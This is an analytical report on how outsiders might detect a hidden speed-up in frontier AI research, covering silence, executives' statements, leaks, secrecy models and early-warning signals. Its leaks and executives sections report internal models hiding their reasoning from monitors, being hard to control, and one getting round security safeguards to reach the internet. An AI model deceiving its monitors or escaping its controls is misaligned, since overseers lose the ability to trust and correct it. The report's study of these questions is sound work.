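This changes what an observer should conclude from silence. Suppose the observer starts with a 10% belief in a surge, hears nothing for six months, and would hear nothing if there were no surge. If 500 people would know about a surge, the silence should reduce that belief to about 0.03%. If only 40 would know, the belief should fall only to 6.4%. An observer who learns of a lockdown but still treats silence as strong reassurance could become far too confident that nothing is happening.

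Tighter security weakens some of the other signals too. Researchers in a closed project publish less, and people who leave the lab know less about what their colleagues were doing. Better-isolated tests cause fewer incidents that an outside victim could report. Security has much less effect on satellite images of cooling towers, totals in audited accounts or the performance of released products, so an observer should give those more weight after a lockdown.

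If a lab's security restrictions stop people from talking about them, outsiders may never learn that the restrictions exist. The public heard about OpenAI's tents because several people close to the company described them to a newspaper. Outside evaluators are a partial exception, because a lab can give them access to a project that it hides from everyone else. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR and two other organizations "employee-like access", but the public still depends on what those evaluators are free to publish.

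## How far can executives' words and actions be trusted as evidence?

When a lab restricts a project to a few dozen people, its executives may be the only ones in that group who regularly speak in public. They also own shares in the company, compete with other labs and lobby governments, so they may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

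Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and can't be held to it. An executive who tells a podcast that amazing things are coming loses very little if they never arrive. A costly signal is an action worth taking only if the message behind it is true. In Michael Spence's classic example from 1973, a degree can show employers that someone is able even if it taught them nothing useful, as long as less able people find a degree harder to earn. The action must be harder, more expensive or less rewarding for someone who is bluffing, not just difficult or expensive for everyone.

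By this test, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is a poor signal of a surge. In six weeks, the company gains about 3.3 points on its capability index at its faster pace and 1.8 at its old one, so a lab in a surge would lose more progress from the delay than a lab that was faking one. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders were worried about safety, since leaders who weren't worried would have had less use for the extra time. Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to bring forward their switch to new encryption is a better signal of a surge, because they paid for something that would be of little use to a company that had found no weaknesses in the old kind.

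Anthropic's delay of its next model may not have cost its investors anything. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the model would be very strong. The AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally, was also increasingly critical of the company at the time, so the delay might have helped repair that relationship.

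### Reasons to exaggerate or play down

Executives' most obvious reason to exaggerate is money. On 4 June 2026, three days after announcing its draft S-1, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself. It also backed a pause in development if well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the timing made some observers suspect hype. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

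Warnings can also help with recruitment. Amodei wrote in his November essay that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for.

Influence over policy is a third motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would slow its rivals, which the company denies. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei replied to similar criticism in August by saying Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. But the company has a lot at stake in new laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

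An executive might play down a breakthrough because admitting it could bring restrictions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that fears about hacking had forced US officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An announcement could also alarm the public or show rivals that a problem can be solved. These motives are plausible but much harder to document, because an executive who successfully hides a breakthrough leaves no obvious statement to check.

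### Six statements and what followed

The table scores six statements by leaders of frontier labs about unreleased models, or about how AI was changing the way software and new models are built. Outsiders could check each outcome, at least roughly, by 5 December 2026. The three well-known statements are Altman's, Chen's and Amodei's from 2025. The other three are a launch date that was missed, a target that a lab set for itself and a recent claim about the pace of progress. The sample is not random, because people tend to remember statements that events made look wise or foolish, so the share that came true is weak evidence about executives in general.

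| Speaker and date | Claim | Outcome | Delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 16 November 2023 | In the last couple of weeks, he had seen OpenAI "push the veil of ignorance back and the frontier of discovery forward" | OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 | 10 months | Plausible, but too vague to score |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 10 March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026 | 14 months | Right direction, probably late |
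| Elon Musk, xAI, August 2025 | Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year | SpaceX's 2026 S-1 described the model as still in training | Missed the date by months | Wrong |
| Mark Chen, OpenAI, early December 2025 | OpenAI had internal models that "perform at the level of Gemini 3" and would release them soon | OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December | Less than two weeks | Right |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI would build an autonomous AI research intern by September | OpenAI said on 6 September that it had done so | Under six months | Right, in OpenAI's own judgement |
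| Dario Amodei, 12 September 2026 | AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer | METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled | Under three months | Broadly right, with a wide range of error |

Altman's remark comes closest to an early warning of a surge, because public scores later began to rise faster, with o1. By his count, the moment he described was the fourth of its kind in OpenAI's history, or about one every two years. He didn't say what he had seen, so a listener in 2023 could not have known what to expect or when. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first results that made him confident in reasoning models to mid-2023. That was months before the period Altman described, so Altman may have meant a later result from the same work or something else.

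Amodei made his coding forecast in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. He added that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year, but did not say whose code he meant. He was wrong if he meant everyone's, but it is less clear whether he was wrong if he meant Anthropic's. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was already true there, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of more than 80% for May 2026, eight months after the latest date in his forecast. "More than 80%" could still mean 90%, and the two figures may not count code in the same way.

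Chen had a reason to exaggerate, since Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier and OpenAI needed to reassure its customers. But he promised a release soon, so a false claim would quickly have embarrassed the company. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro on some benchmarks and trailed it on others. His claim was accurate, but it was evidence that OpenAI was keeping up with Google's public model, not that its research had sped up.

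The research intern is harder to judge because OpenAI chose the target and decided when it had met it. In March, Arnett (2026) reported the September deadline in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI announced success, it disclosed that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A human intern would probably need help too, so the claim may be fair, but outsiders had no agreed standard to test it against.

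In this small sample, claims about past events held up better than promises with a date, which makes sense because finished work can't be delayed.

### Warnings that seem to cost the speaker

Two of the most important statements of 2026 came within a week of each other in September, and neither seemed likely to help business. Pachocki published his essay three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Citing internal results, he wrote that he had "a strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained" until AI was improving itself. He proposed turning labs' voluntary safety policies into standards that a lab would have to meet before developing its models further. Independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them.

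Pachocki expected progress to continue at its current speed, but Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it had already sped up, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an effort to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Under his plan, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

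There is good evidence that both men meant what they wrote. Pachocki admitted that one of OpenAI's main safety methods, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, was becoming less reliable. This helps the company's critics and is unlikely to win it customers. Two days later, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So OpenAI did have strong internal results, although a proof is evidence of high capability rather than rapid progress. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, which would have been a strange choice if he had invented the speed-up.

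The essays also make sense as strategy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require other labs to adopt practices it already has. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), had similarly complained in June that a leading lab that wanted a slowdown would stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it, whereas Anthropic was doing the opposite.

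The case against OpenAI rests more on its actions. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, even though Pachocki had named auditors as possible enforcers. As chief scientist, Pachocki may not control the company's lobbying, so it is weaker evidence about his sincerity than about what OpenAI will do. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

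It's impossible to tell from a call for common limits whether an executive is frightened or calculating, because either would want rivals to slow down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. A lab's unilateral actions are therefore more informative. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Nine months later, the company postponed a training run on its own. Faster progress could explain why its leaders changed their minds, but so could politics or the summer's security incidents.

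An observer can weigh an executive's claim without judging whether the executive is sincere, by comparing how likely the executive would be to make it if it were true and if it were false. Suppose a chief executive has a 60% chance of announcing a surge if there is one, and a 20% chance if there isn't, because the announcement might help with fundraising or policy. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the announcement would raise a 10% belief in a surge to 25%.

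Similar statements from other people add less evidence than they seem to, because these people read one another's essays and respond to the same events. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) describes calls for restraint by Anthropic in June, Altman in late July and Amodei in September. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and Pachocki had both signed July's open letter on pacing AI. Treating four statements as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 10% belief to 90%, which would be a serious mistake if three of the speakers were mostly agreeing with the first.

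### What changes when a lab sells shares

Since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Anthropic has had more to lose from a false statement. Investors in a private company can also sue over fraud, but a listed company has far more shareholders, and they can use its daily share price to measure their losses. They generally have to show that a statement was false or misleading about something important, and that the speaker knew this or was reckless. US courts usually treat vague optimism as sales talk. They also give some protection to forecasts that come with proper warnings, though not to those a company makes in its IPO. A lab's listing is therefore a reason to put more trust in its claims that a particular model can do a particular thing, but not in general statements such as "we are very excited about our research".

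A company preparing to sell shares also enters a quiet period, when US rules limit publicity that could raise demand for the shares. Lawyers often advise caution until 25 days after trading begins. However, the rules generally allow a statement more than 30 days before the public filing if it doesn't mention the sale. Amodei's September essay appeared 44 days before Anthropic publicly filed its S-1, and his November essay appeared 11 days after its shares began trading. The quiet period did not stop him from discussing the pace of AI development.

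Lawyers may have affected how Anthropic described the pace of AI progress. In September, Amodei wrote on his own website that progress had already sped up drastically. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's amended S-1 said only that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. That definition may be stricter than what Amodei had in mind, but observers should expect softer wording in any document that investors can sue over.

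A stock market listing may also mean that outsiders hear fewer hints. A listed company that gives important information to selected investors must also give it to the public, so its executives have to be more careful at private dinners. Silence from a listed lab is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is happening than silence from a private lab.

### What executives do

No executive at an AI lab is known to have held or sold shares because of a hidden advance. The idea that insiders would keep their shares during a surge is conjecture.

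In at least one documented case, long hours followed a breakthrough. Pachocki recalls that he and a colleague spent the night at the office after the reasoning results of mid-2023, thinking about machines much smarter than people. Outsiders learned of this three years later. An executive who cancels a holiday or starts sleeping at work might be reacting to something similar, but the cause could also be a product launch, a security breach or a lawsuit.

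Government meetings are easier to see, but their subject may stay secret. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in early August that Altman had talked with the White House about tools for slowing AI if that became necessary. VandeHei later revealed that labs and the government were also privately discussing cryptographic weaknesses that summer. Someone who had suspected a secret from the number of meetings would have been right, but with little justification, because officials were already dealing with several strong models and a petition from more than 1,200 lab employees, so frequent meetings were likely anyway.

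Preparations can show what executives expect. Anthropic's research institute has asked how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion that would test the decisions of lab leaders, boards and governments. Its head, Jack Clark, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which also called the institute's agenda "a positioning play". Planning a drill takes little effort, so it is stronger evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously than that a surge has begun.

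A lab gives up more when it reorganises or pauses than when it makes a statement. Anthropic is moving 100 or more people to safety and security projects from the teams that train its models and run them efficiently, according to Rojas. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was responding to something a model had already done, so its delay is direct evidence of a capable and poorly controlled internal model.

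Small changes in routine may reveal more about the research. By September, several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours where researchers could get help with technical problems, because AI agents were handling much of that work. A lab would have little reason to stage such a change for the public, but outsiders know about this one only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

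## How much weight do leaks and whistleblowers deserve?

Outsiders also learn things that a lab did not choose to publish, through accidental disclosures, anonymous sources, or whistleblowers (insiders who report something they think is dangerous or illegal). Three leaks about unreleased models show how reliable such information is.

| | Q*, November 2023 | Claude Mythos, March 2026 | Unreleased models, November 2026 |
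|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Two anonymous people | Anthropic's own draft announcement | More than two dozen anonymous people |
| Most specific claim | A model could do grade-school mathematics | Anthropic had finished training a model that far outscored Opus 4.6 | Internal models hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them |
| Measurements published | None | None | None |
| Corroboration | Altman indirectly confirmed the project, but others denied part of the story | Two outside researchers examined the files, and Anthropic confirmed the model the same day | Neither company denied it in its published reply |
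| Outcome | The project led to o1 ten months later | Anthropic announced the model 12 days later | Anthropic paused general releases within a week, but the size of the lead is still unknown |

### Q*, a real project in a doubtful story

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then reported that several researchers had written to the board beforehand about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Its two sources called the letter one of several reasons for the firing. One of them said that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough towards human-level AI. The same source said that Q* did mathematics at the level of grade-school students, but that researchers were excited about where this might lead. Reuters had not seen the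 letter and could not verify what Q* could do.

The part about the firing was probably wrong. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* quotes a Verge source who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no role. Two more people gave the same account in The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), and said it wasn't clear that anyone had written a letter. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm's review found that the decision did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a member of that board, testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour that included a lack of candour, according to Fortune (2026).

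The project itself was real. Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak", which The Decoder took as indirect confirmation. By July 2024 OpenAI had renamed Q* to Strawberry, and two people described seeing demonstrations of it, according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral. That September, Sriram, Paul and Tong (2024) reported in *OpenAI launches new series of AI models with 'reasoning' abilities* that the new o1 series of reasoning models came from the same project.

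Someone who ignored the letter and remembered only that OpenAI had a promising new method for mathematics would have had ten months' notice of an important advance. In 2023 it would have been hard to know to dismiss the letter but believe the report about the method, because both came from the same anonymous people. The leak also came months after the results that convinced Pachocki in mid-2023.

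### Mythos, a leak by accident

The most reliable of the three leaks came from a default setting, not a whistleblower. Anthropic's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed that setting, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Many were old banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos.

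The draft called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). It also described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Two outside security researchers had found and reviewed the files, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was testing the model with a few customers.

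This was good evidence of a large step in capability, and the company's own index later showed one. But the draft already had headings and a publication date, so the leak only brought the news forward by 12 days. In 2018 Apple accidentally exposed the names of new iPhones only a few hours before their launch. Accidental leaks from a publishing system mostly reveal what a company is about to announce, and a lab that meant to hide a surge would not be drafting an announcement about it.

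### Two dozen sources and no measurements

Mills had far more sources in November 2026 than Reuters had for Q*. Her sources said that recent advances had made internal models difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some models gave false explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models.

The Axios report included no benchmark scores, model names or dates, so outsiders can't calculate how far ahead the models were or how quickly they got there. Even the comparison with public models is uncertain, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only 15 days earlier and some sources may have spoken to Mills before the release.

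Two dozen sources are very unlikely to have made up the same account, but they could all be mistaken, because people at the same lab attend the same meetings and may be repeating one researcher's judgement. Those who talked may also have been more worried than those who didn't. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety, which gave them a reason to emphasize the most alarming results.

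Anthropic had already disclosed one strong unreleased model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic staff used "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

A noticeable improvement in August and a "far more powerful" model in November could mean that progress was very fast in between. They could also mean that Model 2 was never Anthropic's best model, or that worried employees and a company report describe the same lead differently. Two dated scores on the same test would have helped settle this. Without them, Mills's report is strong evidence that both labs have much better models than they sell, but only modest evidence of a surge.

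### Why people might ignore a true alarm

A real warning has to be noticed among a constant stream of false ones. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes accounts on X that use rows of siren emojis to spread rumours about unreleased models. After an OpenAI employee posted about the company's coding agent, some people used numerology to guess when the Astra model would come out.

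Suppose such accounts announce a coming breakthrough 100 times a month, give or take about 10 by chance. If a surge led insiders to write five genuine posts, nobody could detect them from the total. A lab could make this worse by planting fake leaks so that readers would dismiss the real ones, although there is no good evidence that any lab has done so.

Insiders also have legal reasons to stay vague. AI labs normally require staff to keep company information confidential. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox reported them.

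The most convincing evidence usually belongs to the lab. An employee who copies a model's outputs, test logs or internal messages may break a contract and trade-secret law. A cautious employee will therefore describe the evidence without handing it over, and outsiders will find it hard to tell that description from a rumour.

### What would be convincing?

The best evidence of capability is an output that outsiders can check and no public model can produce, such as a proof or a working attack on software. To support a claim about a surge, a whistleblower would need dated scores for four or five successive internal models on one test. Logs of how much research the lab's AI agents completed each month would also help, if they covered a long enough period.

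The independence of sources matters more than their number. If a researcher, a data-centre supplier and a government official all describe the same acceleration, they probably learned of it separately. A source can also build trust by giving details that outsiders can check later, such as a model's name and the month of its release.

Journalists can sometimes report on evidence without publishing it. Fortune, which broke the Mythos story, asked a researcher at the University of Cambridge to assess the files and then asked Anthropic about them. A newspaper could do the same with test logs and print only its conclusions. This would give readers more to rely on and help protect the source.

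### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it somewhat more likely that officials will hear about a dangerous surge. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53 does much less to help the public hear about a surge. Its whistleblower rules cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who notices that training has sped up may not qualify. The rules protect reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to newspapers. The protected reports are exempt from California's public-records law, although from 2027 the attorney general must produce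 a yearly summary without identifying details.

A more basic gap is that faster research isn't illegal. An employee would have to argue that the surge created a serious danger, or that the company had broken the law by hiding it. Staff of a publicly traded lab could report misleading statements to the SEC, which can pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of a large penalty. That gives them a strong incentive to report, but it applies only if the lab has said something false.

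### Grimes's model of how secrets fail

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of exposing it in a year, the chance that nobody does so in that year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses the chance that somebody does as a yearly rate of failure. The probability that the secret has come out after *t* years is then:

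*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

He estimated *p* from three scandals that an insider had exposed. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out.

| Secret | People who might have known | Years until exposure | Estimated chance of exposure per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
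| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the lowest leak rate to favor the popular conspiracy theories he was testing. Even at that rate, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 NASA employees would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years.

A reader, nmrqip (2016), soon pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula fails when the number of people changes, and that some of Grimes's curves implied an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*. His main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of people.

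The corrected formula still gives odd results for large groups. The yearly rate cannot exceed 1, so even if everyone on Earth knew a secret, the formula would give it a 37% chance of surviving the first year. No secret can reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than about three years. This makes little difference for a project with 50 people, but the 3.7 years for the moon landing mostly reflects the formula's limit.

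The estimates of *p* are a bigger problem. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that three cases are far too few, especially when one gives a rate more than 50 times the others. The Correspondent notes that Grimes could count only secrets that had come out, which would make *p* too high. His headcounts would make it too low. He assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, and acknowledged that this was probably far too many. If only 1,000 knew, the estimated rate would be 30 times as high.

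The model also gives much less reason to expect leaks from small groups than from large ones. Ross (2022) calculated in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that at Grimes's lowest rate, a secret shared by 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

### A leak rate for AI labs

At Grimes's lowest rate, a lab with 2,000 staff would have a major leak about once every 120 years. Altman has himself admitted that OpenAI leaks, according to Futurism's *Star F\*ckers*. Suppose instead that the 2,000 staff produce four major leaks a year. The rate is then 4 ÷ 2,000 = 0.002 per person per year, almost 500 times Grimes's lowest figure and eight times his highest. For a project known to 50 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

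1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5%

AI labs probably leak more than spy agencies because the penalties are smaller. An NSA employee who reveals a secret programme risks prison, whereas a lab employee who tells a reporter about a new model risks losing a job and may be able to find another at a rival lab.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in a year, at Grimes's lowest rate | At 0.002 per person | At 0.02 per person |
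|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 2.0% | 18% |

The 0.002 figure is an assumption and could be too high or too low. It covers leaks of any important secret, and an employee may know dozens, so the rate for one particular secret could be much lower. But people talk more when they are frightened, which could push the rate up. Anthropic and OpenAI have about 13,000 staff between them if OpenAI has met its hiring plan, and at 0.002 that would mean 26 leaks a year. Mills found roughly that many people for a single article, although not all of them were necessarily staff.

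Her article also suggests that people's decisions to talk are not independent of one another. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes the process as memoryless, meaning the risk of exposure doesn't depend on how long the secret has lasted. In a lab, one disclosure may encourage others, and the risk should rise as a surge becomes more obvious to staff. The model therefore probably overstates the chance of an early leak and understates the chance of a late one.

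If each person who knows about a surge has a 0.2% chance of leaking it per year, the absence of leaks is only weak evidence against a surge. With 50 such people, there is a 95% chance that nobody would leak it in six months. An observer who starts with a 10% belief in a surge and hears nothing should lower it only to 9.6%. The earlier example of a compartmentalized project assumed 0.2% per month, about 12 times this rate, so it made silence look more reassuring.

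The cryptography discoveries of 2026 fit the lower rate reasonably well. They stayed secret for months, and if 200 people knew about them for four months, the chance of a leak at a rate of 0.002 per person per year would be about 12%. But some of those people were government officials used to handling classified information, who probably leak less than lab staff.

### Fewer people who know

AI agents reduce the chance of a leak by doing work that would otherwise require telling more people about a secret project. Suppose a project needs 50 researchers, and agents start doing 80% of the work. Ten people can then run it at the same pace, and the yearly chance of a leak falls from 9.5% to 2%. If the lab also uses AI to monitor staff computers, and this halves each person's chance of leaking, the yearly chance falls to 1%.

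Early in a surge, the lab still needs its researchers, and those it later moves to other projects will remember what they saw. Suppliers, board members and officials may also know about the surge.

Agents can also expose a project, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. A lab that replaces people with poorly controlled agents may have fewer anonymous sources but more accidents that reveal the project.

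### Bets by insiders

An employee can also leak information without telling anyone, by betting on it. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of roughly 20%. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on such markets. Wired also cited the data company Unusual Whales, which found that 13 new accounts had bet about $309,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

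If the price of a prediction-market contract jumps from 20 to 60 cents, the implied odds have risen sixfold. But an outsider can't tell whether the buyers were employees or people who had read a rumour on X. The signal also comes late if insiders wait until a launch is certain before they bet.

Insiders can't collect on a bet about a surge that stays hidden, because the contract pays out only when the event becomes public. They could still bet on something a surge would make more likely, such as their lab having the top-scoring public model by a certain date. But if the lab kept its best models to itself, they would lose that bet despite being right about the surge.

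## Which signals come before a surge and which come after?

Construction and chip orders can give a year's warning or more of a surge, but only if the surge depends on new hardware. Nearly all other signals become visible once the surge is under way. Insiders who bet on a launch, for example, tend to do so only hours beforehand.

The table below gives the delay from the start of a surge to the day outsiders could notice the signal, unless an entry states a different starting point. Too few surges are known to measure typical delays, so "measured" means only that somebody has timed a comparable delay in at least one real case, or that the law sets the delay. "Judgement" means a rough estimate.

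| Signal | Link in the chain | Leads or lags | Typical delay | Basis | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre construction | Money and hardware | Leads | 8 to 24 months before the chips run | Measured | Customer demand |
| Chip orders | Money and hardware | Leads | About 3 months from sale to use | Judgement | Customer demand |
| Multi-year purchase commitments | Money and hardware | Leads | Months to years before delivery | Measured | Scarce chips |
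| Renting an existing site | Money and hardware | Either | Less than a month before use | Measured | Customer demand |
| Shift of compute from customers to research | Allocation of compute | Either | Weeks | Judgement | Customer demand |
| Quarterly accounts | Allocation of compute | Lags | 40 to 45 days after the quarter ends | Measured | Dearer chips |
| New kinds of job advertisement | Research activity | Either | 1 to 3 months | Judgement | Growth, reorganization |
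| Fewer data annotators | Research activity | Lags | Several months | Judgement | A lost contract |
| Unusual departures | Research activity | Lags | 6 to 9 months | Judgement | Normal turnover |
| A topic missing from publications | Research activity | Lags | About a year | Judgement | Ordinary secrecy |
| An outside evaluator's report | Capability | Lags | Several months | Judgement | Choice of benchmarks |
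| Cheaper AI at the same performance | Capability | Either | Several months | Judgement | Price competition |
| Tighter security | Internal use | Either | From weeks before training to 10 months after release | Measured | Spies, accidents |
| Executives' statements | Any | Either | About 3 months, for a past advance | Measured | Fundraising, lobbying |
| Leaks | Any | Usually lags | Several months, as with Q* | Measured | Rumour, exaggeration |
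| Scientific results, government warnings | Effects outside | Lags | 10 weeks to 6 months, for cryptography | Measured | Strength in one field |
| Accidents during testing | Effects outside | Lags | Unpredictable | Judgement | Careless testing |
| Product releases | Release | Lags | 9 weeks to 7 months for one model, longer for a trend | Measured | Launch timing |
| Insiders' bets | Release | Lags | Under 2 days before a launch | Measured | Rumour |

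The best early signal, how much AI is speeding up AI research, is hard to see from outside a lab. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), calls it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. The report recommends that labs track it themselves, because inferring it from indirect signals would be "far less reliable". It rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, but notes that computing power alone isn't enough to produce capability.

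*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) treats models' scores on research tasks as a leading indicator of whether AI could do a lab's research. The scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. A more direct sign is how much computing power a lab's own AI agents use compared with what its customers use. If both amounts triple, the company is probably just growing, but if the agents' share of the total triples, the agents are probably doing more of the research.

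They also suggest tracking computing power as a share of all research spending, which should rise as AI replaces staff. This is a blunt measure for a lab that already spends most of its research budget on computing. If a lab spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, doubling its computing spending raises the share only from 80% to 89%. A larger training run could cause the same increase.

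Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some figures on how much of their research AI does. But neither has proposed a level at which it would limit automation, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The paper also describes counts of defects in AI-written work as a lagging indicator, since somebody has to find the defects first.

### Hardware-driven and software-driven surges

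The early signals in the table may not appear if better software drives the surge. A surge that needs new hardware gives the longest warning, about eleven months for a project as fast as Colossus 2 and closer to two years at an ordinary site. In a software-driven surge, the earliest signs are probably a shift of computing power inside the lab, tighter security and leaks. The next table compares the two cases, with timings based on judgement.

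| Signal | Hardware-driven surge | Software-driven surge |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and chip orders | About one to two years before | No unusual ones before, perhaps some after |
| Shift of compute to research | May be small, because the total is growing | Around the start |
| Tighter security | Before the large training run | Around the start, or after a surprising result |
| Leaks | Suppliers may talk before the start | Mostly from staff, after the start |
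| Quarterly accounts | Costs rise before the start | Costs may not change |
| Product releases | After the start | After the start |

Construction will also come before a software-driven surge, because the large labs are always building. An observer could later mistake a new data centre for a warning sign, even though the lab would have built it anyway.

Later purchases depend on whether research labour can replace computing power, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If it can't, a software-driven surge soon runs short of chips for experiments, and the lab has to buy more or slow down. Unusual purchases would then follow the surge. If it can, the lab may never need to make an unusual purchase.

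### How fast could a software-driven surge run?

How much a signal's delay matters depends on the speed of the surge. In four months, a lab working at twice its old pace makes eight months' worth of progress, while one working at ten times its old pace makes more than three years' worth.

The research nonprofit Forethought published Davidson and Houlden's (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guess that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

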